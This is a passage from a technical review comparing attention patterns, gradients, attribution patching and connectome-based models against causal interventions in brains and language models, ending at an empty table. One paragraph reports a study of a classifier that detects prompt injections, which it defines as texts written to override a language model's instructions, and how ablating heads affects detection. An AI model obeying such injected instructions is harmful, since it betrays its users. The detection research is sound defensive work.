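The same shrinkage helps with links that really are absent. After 2,000 steps it halves each error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. A prior with a tenth of the variance would cut the squared error to less than a hundredth, but a wrong value would then take ten times as much data to correct. If $\gamma^2$ were exactly zero, no amount of data could correct a wrong value, so Pospisil and colleagues add a small constant to the variance of every link. The model that Creamer and colleagues fitted to the worm fixes unmapped links at zero, so the only way to find a link missing from the map is to add connections and see whether the predictions improve.

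In the fly simulation, the squared error was at least ten times as large without the prior as with it, whatever the amount of data. With the longest recordings, the estimate that used the prior explained the vast majority of the variation in the true weights, while the one without it did worse than guessing the average weight every time.

These figures come entirely from simulation, under conditions that suited the method. The researchers drew the true weights at random around the connectome's values, so the prior was correct about every absent link but only approximate about the strengths of existing ones. They also chose the best settings for the prior in advance and made the laser signal ten times as strong as the noise. They warn that the estimates would converge slowly with a weak laser or a lot of noise. In separate simulations, the estimates still converged when the prior was completely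 wrong.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only one state of the fly. When Pospisil and colleagues applied the method to a more realistic simulation with nonlinear neurons, the estimate converged to the Jacobian at the neurons' current voltages. A stronger laser pushes the neurons through more states and blurs the estimate, which is a reason to keep stimulation as weak as possible. The researchers add that synapse counts would be proportional to the Jacobian only in narrow circumstances, because voltages and other properties vary from neuron to neuron.

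Pospisil and colleagues also used the connectome to suggest which neurons to stimulate first. They treated signed synapse counts as the weights of a linear network and looked for the activity patterns that would last longest. On average, about 50 neurons accounted for most of each of the ten strongest patterns. The strongest corresponded to a visual circuit that other researchers had recently analysed and that seems suited to comparing motion across the fly's two eyes. But strength falls slowly from one pattern to the next. The thousandth is still about a tenth as strong as the first, so a full account of the fly's brain would need many stimulation experiments.

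Nobody appears to have estimated an effectome in a living fly. Doing so would require recording voltages and independently stimulating identified neurons in the same animal, and in 2024 nobody had combined the necessary techniques in flies. A September 2026 review by Kyllmann and Keesey still presents the effectome as a framework, but it describes experiments in living flies that confirmed predictions from other connectome-based models. In one, a simulation of the nerve cord predicted that neurons driven by DNb08, a previously untested cell type, would generate a rhythm. When researchers activated DNb08 with light, the flies made rhythmic leg movements that differed from walking. This supports the circuit's predicted role but doesn't measure the strength of its links.

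### Training on a task

Researchers can also fit a model without any recordings if they know what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. Two neurons could interact only if they were linked in the connectome. The strength of a link was its number of synapses times a scale factor shared by all links between the same two cell types. Its sign came from the transmitters and receptors involved.

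The model has about 1.5 million connections but only 734 free parameters. These are the scale factors, plus a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type. The researchers set them by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without measurements of neural activity.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more when light gets brighter, and others when it gets dimmer. The median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types where it was known, and the best model was correct for 30. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells, the fly's known motion detectors, respond selectively to the direction of motion.

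Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With the full connectome but random values for the free parameters, the model still predicted preferences for brighter or dimmer light but predicted direction selectivity poorly. Models trained on the task with only a list of which cell types connect, without the wiring between individual cells, also made poor predictions. Trained models that included which cells connect, but not the number of synapses, could predict that a cell was selective for direction but not which direction it preferred.

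The 50 models shared the full connectome and the task but reached different solutions. They fell into three groups by the response of T4c, a cell type that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion in the second (5.316), and had no preference in the third (5.357). The first group, which matches real flies, had the lowest error, but the second group's error was less than half a percent higher.

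Most of these tests concern how neurons respond to images, and neither training nor validating the model required stimulating one neuron and recording another. Two models could respond identically to the same images but predict different effects from silencing a cell. The study is therefore good evidence that wiring and a task can predict activity, but weaker evidence that the fitted strengths are the causal ones.

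### Recording a few neurons to choose between models

A single recording showing that T4c prefers upward motion rules out the other two groups of models. The remaining models also correctly predict the responses of two cell types that feed into T4c: Mi4 responds to brighter light and Mi9 to dimmer light. The reversed group predicts the opposite for both.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this effect in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They train a "student" network to match a "teacher" network that stands in for a real brain. The two have the same connectivity but different neuron and synapse properties, as when a researcher has a connectome but no measurements of those properties. A student that performs the same task as the teacher often has different internal dynamics. Training it to match recordings from a small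 subset of the teacher's neurons can make the activity of the other neurons match as well.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the number of neurons to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that the activity combines. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of five patterns, a small sample can reveal how those patterns change over time, and the known connections help determine how the other neurons combine them. Without the connectome, the same approach failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. The theory also ranks neurons by how much recording each one would improve the predictions.

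How much this saves in a real brain depends on the dimensionality of the brain's activity. Pospisil and colleagues infer from the slow decline in their patterns that the fly's activity could be high-dimensional, at least when every neuron receives its own random input. If it is, a small sample might not be enough.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also narrows down how a network's neurons could respond. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reproduce each one from its connections and its task. When the original had 10% of its possible connections, the median correlation between its neurons' responses and those of the copy was 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. Adding a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

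### Testing fitted models on new interventions

A model can reproduce recordings very accurately and still fail when someone intervenes. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, both respond to a stimulus $s$, and recordings always show $a = b = s$. If A drives B so that $b = a$, all three of these rules for A fit the recordings perfectly:

$$a = s, \qquad a = 0.5s + 0.5b, \qquad a = 1.5s - 0.5b.$$

Silencing B sets $b$ to 0. Activity in A then stays at $s$ under the first rule, falls to $0.5s$ under the second and rises to $1.5s$ under the third.

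Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, tested this problem with simulated circuits and with recordings from mice. Lacking a connectome, they used general rules about the cortex. Each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory in all its outgoing connections (Dale's law). Inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area, and connections between areas are sparse. In the example above, these rules exclude the third possibility, because B cannot directly inhibit A, but they do not distinguish between the first two.

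The simulated circuits had two areas, A and B, of 250 neurons each. In one circuit, A drove B with no connections back, and in the other the areas drove each other. The researchers designed the circuits to have almost identical activity when unperturbed. They then fitted two kinds of network to recordings from each circuit: a standard network with unrestricted connections, and a spiking network that followed the biological rules.

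The standard network matched new recordings without intervention slightly better than the biological network did. But when the researchers switched B on or off, its predictions of the change in how often A became active were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the biological network. Silencing B in the standard network made A active on every trial, an exaggerated version of the third rule above. In the real circuits, silencing B changed how often A became active by 0 or 3 percentage points.

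Sourmpis and colleagues removed the biological features one at a time and found that Dale's law and local inhibition mattered most. Replacing the spiking neurons with simpler ones did not significantly harm the predictions.

The mouse recordings showed the same pattern. The standard network matched ordinary trials better, but the biological network better predicted activity when experimenters silenced a brain area with light. The mouse data are a fairer test than the simulated circuits because those circuits were built from separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which guaranteed that they followed the rule about signs.

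This result affects how much credit a model deserves for reproducing activity. The unrestricted network reproduced ordinary recordings better, so anyone who had checked only those would have chosen the wrong model. The worm model from Creamer and colleagues passed a harder test by predicting responses to stimulation in new animals. Morrison and Young reproduced the worm's switches between forward and backward crawling, which is weaker evidence about influence.

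None of these models took its connection strengths from anatomy alone. Lappalainen and colleagues came closest by using relative synapse counts, but they still needed a task to set the scale for each pair of cell types. In every case, wiring or general rules about wiring limited what the researchers had to fit, and they used data or a task to set the remaining values.

A language model's weights already give exact connection strengths and signs, so researchers do not need to fit them. But Pospisil and colleagues' averaging formula would work equally well with another prior. A researcher could use a Jacobian or a weight-based score as the initial estimate of each head's effect, then correct it with a limited number of ablations. As in the fly, this works only if the prior allows for error. If the researcher assumes that low-scoring heads have no effect and never tests any of them, ablating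 the other heads more often will not reveal the mistake.

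## Attention patterns compared with interventions

A language model computes its attention patterns every time it processes a text, so they are the easiest of the three proxies to obtain. They are also the easiest to mistake for an explanation. A plot that shows a head attending from the end of a sentence to the name "Mary" does not establish that "Mary" influenced the next word. Researchers have compared attention patterns with interventions since 2019, first in recurrent networks and later in transformers.

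### What a head takes from each token

A head's output at position $i$ is the sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$, where $v_j = x_j W_{OV}$ is token $j$'s transformed value vector. An attention plot shows only the weights $a_{ij}$.

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, A and B. With an attention weight of 1, A's value vector would raise the right answer's logit by 0.1, and B's would raise it by 4. If the head gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, A contributes 0.09 and B contributes 0.40. B contributes more than four times as much as A with a ninth of the attention.

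An experimenter could test each token either by deleting its contribution and leaving everything else alone, or by masking it so that the head cannot attend to it, which raises the other token's weight to 1.

| Intervention | Head's output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | |
| Delete A's contribution | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Delete B's contribution | 0.09 | −0.40 |
| Mask A | 4.00 | +3.51 |
| Mask B | 0.10 | −0.39 |

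B matters more in the first test and A matters more in the second. A carries almost nothing itself, but it absorbs attention that would otherwise go to B.

Many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token of the text when no other token is relevant. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is available from every position. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If the first token's value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, although its attention plot shows a strong link from every position to the first token.

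An input can also affect the output when the attention map shows little attention to it. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, describes a small transformer trained to read a memory cell given its address. Flipping the bit in that cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for any other cell. With a small memory, the attention maps showed the lookup clearly. With a larger one, the final position barely attended to the correct cell for most addresses, even though the output still depended on it. Patching the residual stream one layer and position at a time showed the bit's value moving from its cell towards the output across several layers.

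### The dispute of 2019

The early studies examined recurrent networks, mostly BiLSTMs. A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Papers often presented the attention weights as showing which words had produced the prediction.

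In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied attention in models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first ranked the words in each text by attention and compared the ranking with two others. One was based on the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with attention held fixed, and the other on how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted.

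Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the BiLSTM, the average τ between the attention and gradient rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. On IMDb film reviews it was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Results were similar when attention was compared with the effect of deleting words.

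Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. The average τ between its attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the BiLSTM's correlations were lower because each of its hidden states can contain information from every word in the text, so attention to a word's state is not necessarily attention to that word.

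Their second test changed the attention weights of a trained BiLSTM while keeping its hidden states fixed. They shuffled the weights at random. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. One negative film review scored 0.01 whether the model attended mainly to "waste" or mainly to "was".

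Mixed hidden states would explain this too. In the extreme case, every state has the same transformed value $v$, and

$$\sum_j a_j v = v$$

for any weights that sum to one. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model had found evidence of the disease, changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words carried most of the evidence.

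In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance, whatever those inputs contain. They trained classifiers on four datasets of reviews and questions, set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This is the masking test from the example above, so it measures the combined effect of removing an input and moving its attention to the others.

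Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in models that attended over a document's sentences, typically ten or fewer, removing the highest weight left the decision unchanged in roughly 86% to 91% of documents. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence. Any test that removes one item at a time can miss the influence of such redundant sentences.

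They then removed inputs in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In ten of the 16 models whose hidden states mixed information from several words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of an input's importance.

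Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Later accounts sometimes misdescribe this reply. Kadem and Zheng, for example, credit it with resolving the dispute by separating plausible explanations from faithful ones and arguing that causal intervention is necessary. Wiegreffe and Pinter do discuss that distinction, but most of their paper consists of four experiments, and they do not argue that interventions are necessary. They accept Jain and Wallace's weak correlations as convincing but dispute the search for alternative weights.

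Jain and Wallace chose new attention weights separately for each text, after disconnecting attention from the parameters that compute it. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that they had not shown that any trained model produces those weights. Many sets of weights give the same result, which is unsurprising because an IMDb review averages 179 words and the prediction is a single number.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested models trained with equal attention on every word. On two news datasets, performance barely fell. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The paper excluded these datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second experiment retrained the same model from different random starting points to measure how much attention varied. It varied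 a great deal for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that alternative attention weights can give similar predictions in those cases.

In the third experiment, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context, and measured how well it learned the task. In the fourth, they trained a new model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. The new model often did so, although its attention could not differ from the original's as much as when Jain and Wallace chose weights for each text separately. They then gave the new model's attention weights to the simpler model. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

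| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's own weights were the best or nearly the best guide on every dataset, and the alternative weights were much worse on three of the four. Trained attention therefore picks out words that carry information about the answer. But the simpler model's scores don't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. Weights that point to the evidence could help the simpler model even if the BiLSTM would have given the same answer without attending there. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the alternative weights should make researchers hesitate before treating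 attention as the one faithful account of a decision.

### Patching and masking in transformers

Attention is harder to interpret in a transformer than in the 2019 models, because a transformer has many heads in many layers, and after the first layer each position already mixes information from several tokens.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer that takes a numbered sequence of coefficients as input and is trained on a problem in number theory. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. But in activation patching, position 31 was the most influential, position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten. The attention head listed for comparison gave position 31 a weight below 0.01. Prime-numbered positions did matter as a group, as the attention pattern suggested, although three of the ten most influential positions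 were not prime.

Researchers can make a similar comparison between sentences in the step-by-step reasoning that some language models write before answering. *Thought Anchors* (2025) looks for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. As *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) explains, researchers find these heads using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. They then score each sentence by how much attention these heads give it from much later sentences.

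*Thought Anchors* compares these scores with a causal method that replaces a sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and measures how its answers change. A third method blocks attention to one sentence and measures how the model's predictions change in later sentences. The paper reports a surprising amount of shared structure across the three methods, but describes the work as preliminary. Some of the agreement could come from sentence position, which the paper notes is a confound for the receiver-head scores.

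Blocking attention can miss indirect effects. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) blocks every head in every layer from attending to an earlier chunk of reasoning, but only at one chosen position. Tokens between the chunk and that position may already have copied the chunk's content, and the position can still get it from them. The test therefore measures the chunk's direct effect on that position, which may be much smaller than its total effect.

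These studies compare attention to a token with the effect of changing that token. Changing the attention pattern itself tests whether the pattern matters. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) did this in models that take extra internal reasoning steps before answering a question about an image. It removed those steps and changed only how the model attended to the image while answering. The model could then answer some of the questions that it could otherwise answer only with the extra steps. Even with what the paper calls oracle attention, the share was only 49% to 60%, so the pattern caused only part of the improvement.

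In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning an attention pattern can explain why an ability appears suddenly during training. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. For each task, they found the first saved version of the model that gave the right answer and the version saved just before it. They then ran the earlier version with one head's attention pattern replaced by the pattern from the later version.

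The head still used the earlier version's value vectors, so any improvement came from the pattern. Most heads did not account for the new ability on their own, but replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right answer.

Many of the most influential heads were attention sinks, especially early in training. Baherwani and colleagues excluded these before choosing the 16 because they wanted heads with interpretable patterns. They dropped any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every position. The remaining heads therefore do not show every pattern that mattered.

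The sinks seem to do nothing, so someone looking at the plots would probably have dismissed them too. The example with tokens A and B suggests why they could still matter. A half-trained head may spread its attention over many tokens and add an unhelpful mixture to the residual stream. Moving its attention to a first token with a small value vector switches the head off, which could raise the right answer's probability. Baherwani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

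Researchers can also avoid the problem by ranking heads according to their actual output, which includes the value vectors. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) did this for a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, texts written to override a language model's instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k.$$

Here $\Delta_{k,h}$ is how far the head's output pushes the decision towards "injection" or "benign", $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share across the network. They tested the score on 30,000 texts, about a third of them attacks, by ablating the six heads with the highest scores on correctly detected attacks.

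The ablated classifier missed 257 more of about 10,000 attacks. Ablating heads chosen by $\Delta$ alone lost 161 detections, and ablating heads chosen by $C$ alone lost 117. But the score did worse on heads that seemed to support correct "benign" decisions. Ablating six of those lost only 9 correct benign decisions out of about 20,000, but 138 attack detections. Bouger and colleagues attribute the small effects to redundancy, which is plausible, but they compared the three rankings only with each other, not with six random heads. Their result is modest evidence that the score finds heads that matter, and weaker evidence that it identifies what each head does.

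### Patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

An attention pattern can be useful even if it has no effect on the behaviour in question. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

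The researchers looked for attention heads that distinguished violations from other positions. A violation is a position where the string so far has more closing brackets than opening ones. They used only familiar strings to find these heads, then tested the models on new strings for which the two rules give different answers. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

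The next experiment replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all available positions. If the heads implemented the nesting rule, this should have made the models follow it less. That happened in models with "violation-detecting" heads, which always attend to violations. But models with "sign-matching" heads followed the rule more closely after the ablation. A sign-matching head attends to violations only if the string ends in one, and otherwise attends to the other positions. Ablating heads one at a time had the same effects, but they were smaller.

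The opposite effects appear when the researchers classify heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they classify heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as in the prediction above, ablation tends to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. But heads classified on the new strings also accompanied the nesting rule, so the study still contains a pattern that occurs with the rule while working against it.

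A common cause can produce this result. Let $T$ be 1 if training has led a model to represent nesting and 0 if it has not. Suppose the sign-matching head appears exactly when this happens, so $H = T$, and suppose the model's tendency to follow the nesting rule is

$$R = T - 0.2H.$$

Models with the head score 0.8 and models without it score 0, so the head's presence predicts the rule perfectly. But removing the head raises the score from 0.8 to 1. This resembles the case where a hidden input made one signal predict another without influencing it, except that the correlation here is across models rather than over time.

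Training settings are one such common cause. The number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay predicted the rule better than the attention heads did when the predictions had been fitted on models with the same settings. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a nesting model above a non-nesting one, was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the heads. On held-back settings, the AUC fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads. The heads therefore carried information that the settings did not, but their predictions were far from perfect.

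Li, Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turned statements into questions. Again, whether a model had a head that attended to the main auxiliary verb predicted which rule it would use. But ablating those heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

Both experiments used many small models trained on the same task, and the researchers knew the possible rules in advance. Someone studying one large model usually doesn't have a set of similar models from which to learn the correlation. An ablation that has little effect is weak evidence that attention is irrelevant. In the bracket models, replacing all the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings.

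### Why a head attends where it does

Knowing that a head attended to "Sally" and copied the name doesn't explain why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic to answer this. Before softmax, and leaving out constants and the rescaling step, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

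$$s_{ij} = x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}.$$

They use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break each residual stream vector into a small number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. If $x_i = \sum_m f_m p_m$ and $x_j = \sum_n g_n q_n$, where $p_m$ and $q_n$ are feature directions and $f_m$ and $g_n$ are their strengths, then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m\,g_n\,\big(p_m W_{QK}\,q_n^{\top}\big).$$

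Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features, one from each position. In practice, other terms cover a constant and whatever the features fail to capture. To decide which heads to examine, the researchers calculate how much each head contributes to the link between an earlier feature and a later one. This "head loading" is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the value-output part turns the earlier feature into the later one, so a sink with a negligible value would have a low loading.

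One test prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the heads that carried the name, the attention score came partly from features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers reduced the one on "Sally", but only where it entered the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change so many heads' scores partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough.

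A second prompt asks whether bananas are yellow. Some heads, called concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the inputs to the heads' attention scores moved attention away from "banana" in the concordance heads and towards it in the discordance heads, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". In this case, where the heads attend determines the answer, so the attention pattern is a good guide once someone knows what the heads do.

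These interventions changed the proposed causes of attention, and both attention and the answer changed as expected. This is strong evidence for the prompts tested, but Kamath and colleagues present only a handful of case studies, and a head may behave differently on other text. The method also explains attention scores but not the final pattern, which depends on the scores of competing tokens. A token with a score of 4 receives 98% of the attention if its only competitor scores 0, but 27% if the competitor scores 5. The researchers can inspect competitors' scores by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

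### When attention is a fair guide

Attention patterns are most reliable when each position still represents one word and a single attention layer leads almost directly to the output. The simple models from 2019 met both conditions. In a large transformer, the nearest equivalent is asking which positions one head drew from on a given text, which an attention plot shows exactly. The plot can also support a broad claim, such as that prime-numbered positions matter, better than it can support a ranking of individual positions.

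An attention weight is a poor measure of how much a token matters when value vectors differ greatly in size, when earlier layers have mixed the tokens, or when several heads can do the same job. Attention sinks are the clearest example of the first problem, which can be corrected without running the model again by multiplying each weight by the size of its value vector. This correction doesn't account for mixing, redundancy between heads, or how changing a token would alter the attention pattern itself.

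Attention patterns can reduce the number of interventions needed even if they predict influence only weakly. Suppose a researcher wants to find the most influential of 200 reasoning sentences. Masking each one in turn takes 200 runs, while masking only the ten that receive the most attention takes ten. Some influential sentences will probably fall outside that ten, so the researcher should also mask a random sample of the other 190 to estimate how many the ranking missed.

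## Jacobians and gradients compared with interventions

Patching GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt, and patching every pair to look for redundancy takes 10,296. A single backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every head, which is enough to estimate all 144 single-head effects. These estimates are exact only for infinitesimal changes on that prompt, so researchers have compared them with real patching.

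### Attribution patching

With $f$ as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and $h$ and $\tilde h$ as a head's original and patched outputs, a Taylor series gives the effect of patching:

$$f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h)) - f(x) = (\tilde h - h)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde h - h)^{\top} H\,(\tilde h - h) + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. If a head's output had only two entries, patching changed them by 1 and 0.2, and the derivatives with respect to them were 0.5 and −2, the estimated effect would be $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$.

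Two forward passes give $h$ and $\tilde h$ for every head, and one backward pass gives the derivatives. The backward pass runs from the output to the input, using each layer's derivatives to calculate those of the layer before, so scoring more heads takes little extra compute. The derivatives account for every path from a head to the output, so the result estimates a total effect.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole method takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Patching GPT-2 small's heads one by one takes 36 times as much. The gap widens as the patching becomes more detailed. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, would take 120,000 runs, or 30,000 times the compute of the estimate. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations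 of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

But the estimate does not replace the 10,296 paired runs. For two heads in the same layer, the first-order estimate of their joint effect is the sum of their separate estimates, so it does not show whether either head can perform the other's function.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. The two agreed well for the outputs of individual heads and for their queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, which is hard to predict from a gradient, especially because the model rescales the stream before each layer reads it. The first MLP layer seems to work as an extension of the token embeddings, which have no meaningful values between one word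 and another.

### How AtP\* repaired two kinds of failure

Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with false negatives, which are components that matter but get a low estimate. A researcher who patches the highest-scoring components will soon discover any false positives, but will never test a component near the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives and corrected both in a method called AtP\*.

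One cause was saturated attention, as in the earlier softmax example. AtP\* doesn't use the slope of the softmax. It recalculates the attention pattern with the patched query or key, which is cheap, and uses derivatives only for the rest of the model:

$$\sum_j \big(\tilde a_{ij} - a_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}},$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ is the recalculated attention weight. Doing this for every query and key costs less than two extra forward passes.

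The other cause was cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the derivative overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is $1.0 - 1.0 = 0$, and the neuron is missed. AtP\* therefore recomputes the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer with the indirect route gives 1.0, and blocking any other layer, including the neuron's own, gives 0. AtP\* divides the sum by 11, which gives about 0.09. This is less than half of the true effect, but it ranks the neuron above those with estimates of zero.

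Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the runs needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Ordinary attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. Most of the improvement for attention came from recalculating the softmax. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. The estimates were only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated texts, where patching changes far more than one name.

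To check for remaining false negatives, they patched random groups of low-scoring components and used the results to statistically bound the largest effect they could have missed. This bound assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up. They also judged the estimates against the results of patching one component at a time, so an estimate could match those results perfectly and still miss a redundant group.

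### Holding attention fixed

Leave-one-out, the word-deletion test from the 2019 attention dispute, takes one run of the model per word, so researchers have looked for gradients that predict its result. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one family of modified gradients, works backwards through the network to divide the output score among the inputs, using special rules in place of some derivatives.

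*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP on BERT, an early transformer, trained to classify film reviews. AttnLRP passes credit back through both the attention pattern and the value vectors. CP-LRP treats the attention pattern as a constant and passes credit back only through the values. It therefore keeps the $a_{ij}W_{OV}$ term of a head's Jacobian and discards the effect of a word on the attention pattern.

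CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out, even though it holds attention fixed and so ignores a real route of influence. Holding attention fixed helped most in the middle and late layers, while in earlier layers it could be better to let it vary. You et al. suggest that the softmax derivative is the problem. It describes the effect of small changes in the scores, but deleting a word changes them a lot, so including a poor estimate of attention's influence can reduce agreement more than leaving it out.

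The ranking depended on the intervention, though. AttnLRP did better on tests that remove or restore many words in order of importance. A method that ignores the attention pattern must also fail when a word matters mainly by changing where a head attends, as in the yellow bananas example.

LRP's special rules can also introduce errors. An example from You et al. uses the function $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. Setting any input to zero reduces the output by 24. AttnLRP's rule for multiplication splits credit equally between two factors, so the result depends on the order in which the network multiplies. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs credits of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Multiplying the ordinary derivative by the input gives the correct 24 for each, because the function is linear in each input when the other two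 stay fixed.

### Exact reconstruction without correct prediction

Freezing more of the model produces a striking result. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, ran a language model on a text and then computed its Jacobian while treating three things as constants: the attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the nonlinear part of each MLP unit. What remains is linear in the input vectors, so the output is

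$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $J_i^{+}$ is the matching block of the frozen Jacobian. This reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million, in several families of models. Golden applied the method to models of up to 70 billion parameters.

A single MLP unit shows why freezing the nonlinear part reproduces the output exactly but doesn't predict interventions. Many models use the function $\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing $\sigma$ gives a line with slope 0.881 that passes exactly through this output. The true derivative is 1.091, because raising $x$ also raises $\sigma$, so the line underestimates the effect of a small change in $x$.

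| | Frozen slope | True derivative | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
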